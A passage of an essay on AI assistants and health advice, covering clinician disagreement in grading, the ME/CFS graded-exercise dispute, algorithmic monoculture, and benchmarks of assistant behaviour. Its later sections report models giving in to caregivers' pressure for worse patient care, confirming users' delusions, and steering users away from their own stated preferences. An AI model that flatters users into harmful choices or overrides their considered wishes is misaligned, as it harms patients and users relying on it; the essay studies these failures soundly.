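More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations. Some of them compared over 1,800 replies from new and old models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

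OpenAI calls this level of agreement "fair". How good it is depends partly on how many replies were easy to approve. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% if they each approved half at random.

Very different patterns of opinion can also produce the same overall figure. Agreement of about 75% could mean that roughly 15% of clinicians dissent on every reply, in which case an assistant could reasonably follow the majority. Or it could mean that clinicians all agree about half the replies and split evenly over the rest, in which case there is no professional consensus about half of what the assistant says.

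Averaging the ratings then hides the disagreement completely. Suppose ten clinicians rate three replies to the housebound man from 0 to 10. Five think he needs human company, and five think he knows what he wants.

| Reply | First five clinicians | Other five clinicians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges him to join a local group | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Accepts his preference and asks what he enjoys | 1 | 9 | 5 |
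| Says everyone is different and suggests a therapist | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The vague reply wins, although no clinician thinks it is the best. A model trained on these averages would learn to be bland, and nothing in its training signal would show that the subject is controversial. The outcome also depends on who is on the panel. If seven of the ten clinicians belonged to the first group, the reply urging him to join a group would average 6.6 and win. A developer could cause this unintentionally by recruiting mostly from one profession.

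Automated grading can make a disputed standard look more settled than it is. The updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance on difficult mental health conversations, well above the rate at which clinicians agreed. These figures don't conflict because they measure different things. The automated grader only checks whether a reply matches the behaviour OpenAI has already defined as desirable.

A developer could instead keep each clinician's rating and the reasons for it. If the ratings fall into two groups, the developer could train the assistant to explain the disagreement. This would cost more, and it would not help when clinicians all make the same mistake. Including people who have been through such crises among the graders would also help. A psychiatrist can judge whether a reply is safe, but a former patient may know better whether they would have kept reading it.

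### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion. Its most distinctive symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even slight effort makes a person much worse. This often starts a day or two later and sometimes lasts for weeks. Some people can work part-time, while others cannot leave their beds.

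From the 1990s, many British specialists treated it with graded exercise therapy. They thought patients stayed ill because they had become unfit through rest and had learned to fear activity. A therapist would agree a manageable level of activity with the patient, such as a five-minute walk, then increase it in planned steps. In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, recommended graded exercise for people with mild or moderate illness.

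Tom Kindlon, who has chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), combined eight patient surveys in *Reporting of Harms Associated with Graded Exercise Therapy and Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2011). Of 4,338 respondents, 51% said graded exercise had worsened their health. The true share is probably lower, because patient groups ran most of these surveys and people the treatment had harmed had more reason to answer. But even a much smaller share would be worrying for a treatment that doctors described as safe.

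### The PACE trial

The largest trial, PACE, seemed to prove the patients wrong. White and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy, and specialist medical care*, randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care, either alone or with one of three therapies. After a year, patients who had added graded exercise rated their physical function 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their fatigue 3.2 points lower on a 33-point scale, than those who had medical care alone. Serious reactions were rare and about equally common in all four groups. In 2013 the researchers reported that 22% of the exercise group had recovered, compared with 7% of the group with medical care alone.

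Patients studied the details and found that the trial's criteria for entry and recovery overlapped. A patient needed a physical function score of 65 or less to enter the trial, but only 60 or more to count as recovered on that measure. Someone could start at 65, get worse, finish at 60 and still meet that part of the definition of recovery. The researchers' original plan had required 85. An Australian patient, Alem Matthees, asked for the data under freedom of information law, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered the university to release them.

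When Wilshire and colleagues applied the original definition, recovery fell to 4% with graded exercise and 3% with medical care alone, which was not a significant difference. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), they also applied the trial's original definition of improvement, which 21% of the exercise group and 10% of the medical care group met. They judged this difference not significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. Nearly all the benefits were in patients' own ratings, and the groups no longer differed after about two and a half years.

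The PACE researchers replied that there was no agreed definition of recovery, that the original threshold was too strict, and that they had good reasons for changing it. They could also point out that twice as many people improved with exercise even under the original plan. But patients knew which treatment they were having, and therapists had encouraged them to think of their symptoms as less threatening. Both could change how patients answer a questionnaire without changing how ill they are. The trial therefore supports a modest average improvement in how patients rated themselves, but not the claim that one in five recovered, whether because of the treatment or not.

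PACE compared similar people fairly, but its poor measure of recovery still misled many doctors.

### NICE changes its advice

In 2021 a new NICE committee, which included patients, judged the evidence for graded exercise to be of low or very low quality. It advised doctors not to offer any programme with fixed increases in activity, or any that assumes patients are ill because they are unfit. It recommended that patients learn to stay within their energy limits instead. Those who feel ready to do more can still have a personal exercise programme with a specialist physiotherapist, which they can reduce if they get worse.

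Several medical colleges objected, and NICE postponed publication for two months. White, who had led the PACE trial, and about fifty other specialists criticised the guideline in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence in the NICE guideline* (2023). They said NICE had adopted a new definition of the illness that required post-exertional malaise, then marked down trials for using older definitions. They also said it had given surveys and interviews more weight than trials when assessing harm, and had described graded exercise as a rigid programme, although therapists in the trials negotiated each step with the patient. They objected, too, that NICE recommended energy management without good trials to support it.

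NICE defended its review, but some of these objections are strong. The last is probably the strongest, because patients who want doctors to take trials seriously cannot exempt the treatment they prefer. The objection about surveys is weaker than it looks. In the trials, skilled therapists treated people who were well enough to attend a clinic. A busy local service that gave a printed plan to someone with severe post-exertional malaise could have done harm that no trial would detect, so both sides could be right about the patients they saw.

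The new advice seems better, though this is less certain than either side usually makes it sound. If the likely gain is modest and temporary, and the possible loss is months in bed, a doctor needs to be very confident before pressing someone to continue.

### What each guideline would teach an assistant

Suppose a woman with ME/CFS tells an assistant that her physiotherapist has asked her to walk five minutes longer each week. After the last increase she spent three days in bed, and she wants to know whether to keep going. Two rubrics in the style of HealthBench, with invented point values, could score the reply like this.

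| The reply... | Points, based on the 2007 guideline | Points, based on the 2021 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| tells her to ease off briefly, then resume the increases | 8 | −8 |
| tells her to stop planned increases and stay within her limits | −8 | 8 |
| tells her to discuss the setback with her physiotherapist | 2 | 2 |

A reply that tells her to ease off, resume and talk to her physiotherapist earns 10 out of 10 points under the older rubric and −6 out of 10 under the newer one. An assistant trained on the older rubric would tell her that setbacks are normal and that she shouldn't lose heart, while one trained on the newer rubric would tell her that her body is giving her a warning. Both would sound equally kind, so she couldn't tell from the tone which assistant was out of date.

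An assistant trained today could still mix the old advice with the new. The old advice spread through textbooks, leaflets and websites from 2007 to 2021, and much of that text remains online. NICE can replace a guideline in a day, but it takes longer to change every model that learned from the old one. Specialists in some countries still recommend graded exercise, so an assistant that follows local practice would give different advice to women with the same illness in different countries.

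A better reply would tell her that NICE now advises against fixed increases, that some specialists disagree, and that nobody has strong evidence for what works best. It would treat her three days in bed as important evidence about her case, and suggest that she hold off on further increases until she has spoken to her physiotherapist. It could also ask whether she has felt this ill after other kinds of effort. If she has, post-exertional malaise is more likely than a coincidental cold.

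The two companies' principles would have helped to different degrees in 2013. An assistant that weighed views by how widely they were accepted would have given the patients' view little space, since official guidance and a large trial both opposed it. An assistant that followed the evidence could have noticed that the trial's threshold for recovery was lower than its threshold for entry, because both numbers were in published papers. Whether it would have told the woman about this depends on how its graders had marked similar answers.

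### One adviser for millions of people

Askell and colleagues recognise that an assistant's answers are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send it similar messages. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

Choosing the response that works best across everyone who might send the same message helps an assistant avoid insulting many people to stop a few who mean harm, but it can also harm a minority whose needs are different. Suppose 1,000 people say they are always tired and ask whether they should exercise. Exercise would help 970 of them, but the other 30 have undiagnosed ME/CFS. "Build up gradually" is the best single piece of advice for the group, but it could make those 30 very ill. The assistant can do better by asking whether effort leaves them much worse a day or two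 later. It will only ask this if the experts who shaped it took that symptom, called post-exertional malaise, seriously.

A patient who gets mistaken advice from one doctor can sometimes get better advice from another. This is less likely when everyone consults the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, studied this with a model of two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own judgment or a shared algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire chooses from the remaining applicants using the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms can end up with worse employees overall than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgment.

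The result does not apply directly to patients, because they do not compete for advice as firms compete for staff. But it shows why the accuracy of a single adviser is not all that matters. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. A patient who asks a second assistant may therefore get the same mistake.

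A shared adviser also makes mistakes harder to discover, because researchers need to compare people who followed the advice with people who did something else. Suppose 10,000 people have an illness. Of these, 7,000 follow the standard advice and 50% improve, while 3,000 follow another approach and 56% improve. A comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the difference would be clear. If an assistant persuades all but 100 people to follow the standard advice, the margin rises to about ten points, and researchers can no longer tell the difference from chance. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it can give researchers a reason to run one.

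Oralism never took over quite so completely. Signing survived at a few places, such as Gallaudet College, so hearing specialists could still compare it with oral teaching.

### When a model learns from its own advice

Models also learn from text by people who have taken advice from earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can entrench people's existing beliefs, including false ones. A model learns a view from people and repeats it with some authority, users become more confident in it, and the next model learns from those users.

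Suppose 60% of people favour a treatment, 40% doubt it, and an assistant always recommends the majority view. If each new version of the assistant persuades a quarter of the remaining doubters, their share falls from 40% to 30% after one version, 22.5% after two, and about 2% after ten. Each version encounters more apparent agreement than the one before, even though nobody has learned anything new about the treatment.

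Qiu and colleagues found this kind of convergence in simulations with language models. They also analysed real conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis but does not establish it, because a new model can also attract different users or lead existing ones to use it for different tasks. The data also concern ideas in general, not medical advice.

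Trials, official reviews and patients' own bad experiences can interrupt the loop by bringing in information from outside it. Developers can also choose which text to train on. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts from nine centuries to study how an AI system might keep up with changing moral views without locking in the current ones. Still, the loop is most dangerous for views about wellbeing, because the people who could correct an error may be few and easy to disbelieve.

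### The case for a shared standard

Many people would be safer if everyone's adviser followed the same professional standard. Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, compared 281 people who chose only alternative medicine for cancers that had not spread with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. Those who chose alternative medicine died at two and a half times the rate of the others. The patients were not randomised, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because separate trials support the standard treatments. An assistant that consistently recommends those treatments will save lives.

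A widely used assistant can also reach people whom doctors cannot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that responded to their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This makes opinions more alike, but it does so by giving people evidence they had not seen.

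Every AI assistant should give the same answer to some questions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a terrified user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT gently tells them that no aircraft can do that, helps them calm down, and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. Other assistants shouldn't agree with the user just to add variety.

The loss of comparisons doesn't justify tolerating quackery either. Johnson and colleagues could measure the harm of alternative medicine only because some patients had refused standard treatment, but no decent adviser would encourage a patient to do that to improve the statistics. When a treatment is well tested, researchers learn little from more patients refusing it, and those patients may die as a result.

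These arguments support a shared standard of evidence, but an assistant applying that standard need not answer every question with the same confidence. It can recommend surgery for an early cancer without hesitation and describe graded exercise as disputed. The difficulty is deciding which questions are settled. In 2012, a developer who consulted the NICE guideline and the PACE trial would probably have counted graded exercise as settled.

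## What assistants do when wishes and wellbeing seem to conflict

An assistant can fail someone by agreeing too easily to something it has good reason to think will harm them or somebody else. It can also overrule them too readily, replacing their idea of what is good for them with its own. Developers warn against both in their written principles, but researchers have found both failures in widely used models, sometimes in models from the same company.

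### When a caregiver wants worse care

Many people ask assistants about someone else's health. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect the patient when the user wants something worse. It uses 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference works, split equally between older people, children and animals. Each case pairs the care its source supports with a clinically worse alternative.

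Another model played the caregiver, who asked what to do in some conversations and kept pressing for the worse option in others. Each conversation ran for up to five turns, and a judge model looked for the first reply that would put the patient at a real disadvantage. The last two columns of the table cover only cases that the tested model answered well at first.

| Model | Sound first answer | Later gave unsound advice to a neutral caregiver | Gave unsound advice to a caregiver who wanted the worse option |
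|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 4% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 19% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74% | 41% | 75% |

The models usually gave the right answer at first, then abandoned it under pressure. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 had failed in 7% of cases by its first reply and in 42% by its second. In one conversation about a baby who spat up milk, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine while still listing the objections to it. Practical worries were especially persuasive. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 65% when the caregiver also stressed how hard the recommended care would be to manage. Some of those replies may have been sensible compromises, since a plan that nobody can carry out does not help the patient.

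The table probably exaggerates the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In the matched ones, a caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 17 in the other's, compared with 47 in the judge model's. The effect had the same direction in all three sets of ratings, but it could be less than half as large as the table suggests.

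The benchmark also takes its right answers from guidelines. If someone had built it in 2012, a wish to stop graded exercise for ME/CFS would have counted as the worse option, and an assistant that sided with a bedbound patient would have been marked as sycophantic. Most guidelines are better than the ME/CFS guideline was then, but we can't tell from this kind of test whether an assistant gave in to pressure or noticed that the patient was right.

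The most worrying result is that an adult child's wishes swayed the models about as much as the patient's own. A soft paternalist would accept a competent man's decision to turn down treatment after hearing the risks, but if his daughter turns it down for him, someone still has to ask him. Mishra and colleagues compared these situations in 112 cases about older people. A preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 35 points when it came from the patient and by 33 points when it came from an adult child. Only 13% of the unsound replies to caregivers who wanted the worse option asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out.

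An instruction to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes helped somewhat. In the cases about children, it cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42% when the caregiver preferred the worse option and had a persuasive manner.

### Conversations that weaken a person's own judgment

Unlike simulated conversations, real ones rarely have a right answer set in advance, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Relying on a machine does not by itself make someone disempowered. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars because they have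 GPS has lost a skill, but can still get where they want to go.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Distorted beliefs: in a severe case, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
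- Distorted value judgments: the user hands moral questions over to the assistant, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance.
- Distorted actions: the user lets the assistant make or carry out decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

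These figures are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

About 0.018% of conversations contained signs of actual harm, where users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. Many had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that it harmed them.

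The assistant seldom imposed itself on these users. They asked what to say, accepted the script and came back for the next one. Sharma and colleagues do not treat such deference as bad in itself, and someone who dreads writing to an ex may be glad of the help. The researchers also warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions. An assistant can avoid both scripting the message for the user and overriding the request by asking what the user wants the message to achieve and then helping them write it.

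### Momentary approval and considered preference

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Developers often train models on which replies people prefer, and this result suggests that such training could reward behaviour that risks disempowering users.

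A thumbs-up expresses momentary approval, which is how someone feels about a reply just after reading it, so it does not show on its own that people don't know what is good for them. A considered preference is what a person prefers after time to think, knowing the main facts and preferably with some experience of the alternatives. Both are stated preferences. Unlike an informed preference, which may be hypothetical, a considered preference is one the person actually has and can tell others about.

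Thumbs-ups were much less common than average in conversations where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. This is partly circular, because the researchers identified such cases partly by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Some users may also have regretted a reasonable message only because it got a cruel reply. Even so, when someone likes a message at first and later disowns it, their initial approval was a poor guide to their own view. An assistant could respect that view without claiming to know better than they do.

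Distorted beliefs are harder to deal with. When users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy against them, they still gave thumbs-ups more often than average. Most expressed no regret because they did not know they were wrong. Waiting for them to reconsider may not help if the assistant keeps agreeing with them. But their mistake is factual, and correcting it does not override their values.

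The high ratings also have innocent explanations. A frightened person may appreciate a direct answer that helps, and the researchers' scale would still count it as potentially disempowering if the person had handed over a moral decision. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. In a separate test, the researchers used a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like and can be used to reward an assistant during training. They took up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and kept the one the model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so training, at least with that model, would not have made the problem much worse or fixed it.

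The ratings therefore give developers good reason to distrust momentary approval but very little to distrust considered preferences. The deaf adults who petitioned against oralism had thought about signing for decades, so evidence that people enjoy flattery is no reason to doubt their judgment.

### Wishes that look strange

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for how well they support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting. One model wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and another, o3, scored the replies.

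| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding without revealing it | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim | Pointing it out | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a romantic partner | Declining and explaining the risks | 37.2% |
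| Defer important decisions | Asks it to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above an ordinary benefit | Helping on the user's terms | 41.6% |

In the last test, a user might prefer a salary of 45,554 to a larger one because it reads the same backwards. Meta's models scored highest, at 56%. Anthropic's scored lowest, at 23%, because they tended to steer people back towards the money. Yet Anthropic's models did best on the benchmark overall, and averaged 61% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 21% for OpenAI's. A model that readily questions requests may do well when questioning is useful but badly when a request is merely odd. The last test uses deliberately silly values, so its results may not carry over to serious ones. But a wish that seems arbitrary to an outsider can matter a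 great deal, as signing did to pupils whose teachers saw no point in it.

The benchmark's scoring reflects a particular view of what is good for people. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs, and explains that the stress of choosing is making them ill, has stated a preference, but a model scores well by declining to choose. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a person could reasonably see some of these cases differently, and their human raters disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The automatic scorer's agreement with the average human was higher, at 0.58. The scorer seems to reflect the typical view fairly well, although the raters did not share a settled view.

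The models scored lowest on asking clarifying questions, the measure most relevant to conflicts over wellbeing. Twelve of the 20 scored below 10%, and only one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked consistently. Even its score fell when the researchers added almost anything to the message, such as a word limit. Newer models may well ask more often. A model that doesn't ask has to guess whether an unusual wish is a mistake, so it may go along with a mistaken wish or overrule a sound one.

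### Advice to autistic people

An assistant can use a diagnosis to make guesses about a user. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 replies from six models to see what happens when a user mentions being autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 documented stereotypes about autism. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. In another, an anxious user asks whether to go on a date that friends have arranged.

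The researchers first checked that the stereotyped trait changed the advice models gave on each dilemma. For example, they compared the advice for users who called themselves introverted with the advice for users who described the opposite trait. Then they compared the advice for users who mentioned autism with the advice for users who did not. If mentioning autism changed the advice in the same direction as mentioning introversion, the model was treating autistic users as introverts.

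When users mentioned autism, most of the models followed stereotypes and more often told them to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stick to what they knew and stay away from romance. These users had said nothing to suggest that they wanted less romance than anyone else.

The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, who disagreed about this advice. Some found it affirming because it gave them permission to avoid situations that exhaust them. Others found it infantilising and worried that vulnerable people would miss chances to meet their social needs. Both reactions make sense, since telling someone to stay home and rest is kind if they want to stay home but discouraging if they were hoping for a push. There were too few interviewees to show which reaction is more common, and even knowing that wouldn't tell an assistant what a particular user wants, so the assistant could ask,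 "Would you like to go if you weren't so tired?"

Wohn and colleagues also describe a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic participants asked for advice about communication at work. The participants preferred a chatbot to a human helper because it was convenient, well organised and earnest in tone. Qualified practitioners thought some of the chatbot's advice was misleading or harmful, and that it was often written from the point of view of someone who isn't autistic. The two groups were judging different things, so this may not be another case of experts overruling the people concerned. Participants could tell whether they liked receiving the advice, but they had to predict whether it would work on a manager, and liking its tone was little help with that prediction.

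### How models talk about disability

Disabled people are in a better position than others to judge whether a remark demeans them. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) asked four models, 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities to rate 200 comments from 1 to 10. Of these comments, 175 were ableist, meaning that they expressed prejudice against disabled people, and 25 were not.

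| Rater | Toxicity of the ableist comments | Ableism of the ableist comments | Ableism of the other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| People without disabilities | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. Their ratings were closer to those of people without disabilities. The largest gaps involved compliments. Disabled people gave a toxicity score of 8.4 to a remark praising a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see", while Gemini gave it 2.6.

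The models also sometimes rated posts as more ableist than disabled people did. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a post warning that a certain word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people rated the post 1.3. A moderator using that score might delete disabled people's own complaints. The researchers found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts that disabled people had called out, so high ratings from disabled people were partly to be expected. This search method would not explain why the models disagreed with one another so much.

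Forty other disabled people read the models' explanations and often found them vague, clinical or condescending. One comment was that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude wrote that this showed a fundamental misunderstanding of disability, but that explanation would fit almost any such remark. A disabled participant explained that many blind people have some sight. Gemini called a prayer for someone's wheelchair to disappear "extremely malicious", while a disabled participant thought people who say such things may just not realise that some injuries are permanent.

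A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), reached a more favourable result. Disabled people and GPT-4o each marked ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested a better version. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets of comments, believing that both came from an AI. They agreed with both about equally, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's comments overall, 23% preferred the human comments and the rest had no preference.

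The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the human comments had lost much of the warmth that Phutane and colleagues' participants had missed in the models. The researchers had told the human annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal stories, then merged their comments into a single version with GPT-4o's help. Still, the result shows that a model can explain ableism in a way that many disabled people find clear and fair. Agreement with the comments was lower for stories about autism, blindness and deafness. Disabled annotators also often disagreed with one another, so an assistant cannot learn a single disabled point of view.

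Deaf people may also get worse practical help. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) gave 21 models pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned a disability. It found that mentioning a hearing, speech or mobility disability had a disproportionate effect on the answers. A small Llama model recommended text-to-speech software and Braille for hearing impairments, and often left out captions and sign language interpreters.

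The overall figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Depending on the model, the tone was at least 5% worse for 50% to 62% of the questions that mentioned a disability, but random variation alone could make it worse in nearly half of the pairs. An automatic word counter may also treat a necessary word such as "impairment" as negative. The Braille advice is stronger evidence because it is useless to a deaf person who can see.

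### How much help people accept

These tests measure what assistants do, but not how much interference people will accept. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about more and less proactive assistants in 23 everyday situations. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which here seems to mean unrequested help that leaves the user in control. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

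However, participants did not always think that an assistant acting entirely on its own reduced their autonomy. They may have objected for other reasons, such as fear of mistakes. A developer who asked only whether a feature limits people's freedom would miss some of these objections. A companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), found that 272 people facing 23 mundane choices most often wanted to delegate part of a task. For example, someone might let an assistant find three dentists and then choose one themselves.

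*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that because AI systems are opaque, people may not realise that a system is limiting their choices, and so may never object. This is another reason for assistants to refuse openly rather than steer people covertly. It also means that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that users are content. Accepting an unrequested reminder about the dentist also doesn't mean that people have agreed to let an assistant cancel their speech lessons.

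### Training for long-run wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one version of their assistant trained for long-run wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. Users would have to turn it on. They could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, citing the user's goals or evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

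The proposal is aimed at harm that builds up too slowly for ratings of single replies to reveal. Suppose a woman keeps asking an assistant whether a man who rarely answers her messages is interested in her. "He's probably just busy" is comforting and could be true. But if the assistant says it every evening for two months, it may help her avoid a conclusion she would rather have reached in the first week.

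Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to train for longer-term results. The cheapest is to reward features of a reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. A more expensive one is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive is to contact users days or weeks later and reward conversations that led to less regret or more progress towards their goals.

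One objection is that such an assistant would be intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that the ordinary version would remain available. They accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but argue that developers already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement, which nobody checks against later outcomes. Others say that a settings menu could solve the problem without new training. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval would keep drifting back to pleasing people. They admit that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels.

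The measurement problem may be worse than they suggest. Suppose 1,000 people use the coach, and 600 benefit while 400 end up worse off. If half of those who benefit answer a follow-up survey but only a fifth of the rest do, the developer hears from 300 satisfied users and 80 unhappy ones. The coach appears to help 79% of users when it helps 60%. Training it on those answers would teach it to keep doing what drove the unhappy users away.

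Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people readily follow personal advice from an AI but are no happier for it. This supports their complaint about current assistants, but it also gives people little reason to trust an assistant that pushes harder. Their comparison with people we trust, such as a therapist, a mentor or a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy, has a similar weakness. Adults choose their therapists and mentors and can leave them, while a child can't choose a parent. The candy example is also about a momentary wish, so we can learn little from it about how to treat an adult's settled view of their own life.

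Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to make human flourishing a technical goal throughout training. They compare current safety work to psychology when it studied mental illness but not happiness. They argue that preventing faults one at a time leaves a model harmless but without a positive goal, and that a model with such a goal might avoid flattery without a separate rule against it. The idea is attractive, but so far it rests mainly on the analogy with psychology.

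Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities customise assistants and would spread oversight among many institutions, to avoid imposing one idea of the good life. This would protect minorities from a single company's mistakes, but not from their own institutions. An oral school in 1900 could have customised an assistant to discourage signing and said this reflected its community's values. Laukkonen and colleagues also want users to choose their own goals, and that choice would need to take priority when a user disagrees with the institution.

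### Keeping to what people say they want

The alternative is for assistants to keep doing what people ask. Anderson and colleagues fairly present the case that training on preferences has produced assistants that are useful and don't moralise, which is what most people want most of the time. A stronger argument is that an assistant following millions of people's different wishes is less likely to make mistakes in the same direction than one acting on a single view of what is good for them.

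Supporters of this proposal can say that an assistant should correct false beliefs, ask about the wishes of anyone else affected, and treat a thumbs-up as weak evidence. If a user asked to be argued out of nicotine but wants some today, they can say the assistant should give more weight to whichever wish the user has thought about. A cruder version without these conditions would fail badly, because it would confirm a man's delusions if he asked it to and let a daughter decide what her father wants.

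With these changes, the two proposals would often produce the same behaviour, because a coach that users choose and can overrule follows their stated preferences. The remaining disagreement is about what should count as success in training. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid job to care for his father, after discussing the decision with his assistant. Six months later he is tired, sees fewer friends and scores lower on a wellbeing questionnaire, but says he would do it again. If developers train the next model on the questionnaire scores, it will learn to talk people out of choices like his. Training on the man's own verdict avoids this, but may also reward an assistant that persuades people to be content with a bad decision.

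## Advising the parents of a deaf baby today

Suppose two hearing parents tell an assistant that their newborn daughter is deaf and will get a cochlear implant, and ask whether they should avoid signing with her. Oral schools confidently told families to avoid signing and were wrong, but their pupils had no implants, so that mistake does not settle the question. The baby also can't yet say what she wants. Her parents' plans reflect what they think is best for her, so an assistant that simply goes along with them is not deferring to her.

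### Implants and early language

A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, turns it into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve, bypassing the damaged parts of the ear. Samuels (2017), in *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students*, contrasts implants with glasses, which help as soon as someone puts them on. A child with an implant needs continuing speech and listening therapy to get the most out of it.

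Spoken language after a cochlear implant varies widely from child to child. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants* (2025) covers 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. Among the English-learning children in Chicago, the average spoken language score rose from 75 before the implant to 292 three years after it. But the standard deviation was 129, so many children were still far below average.

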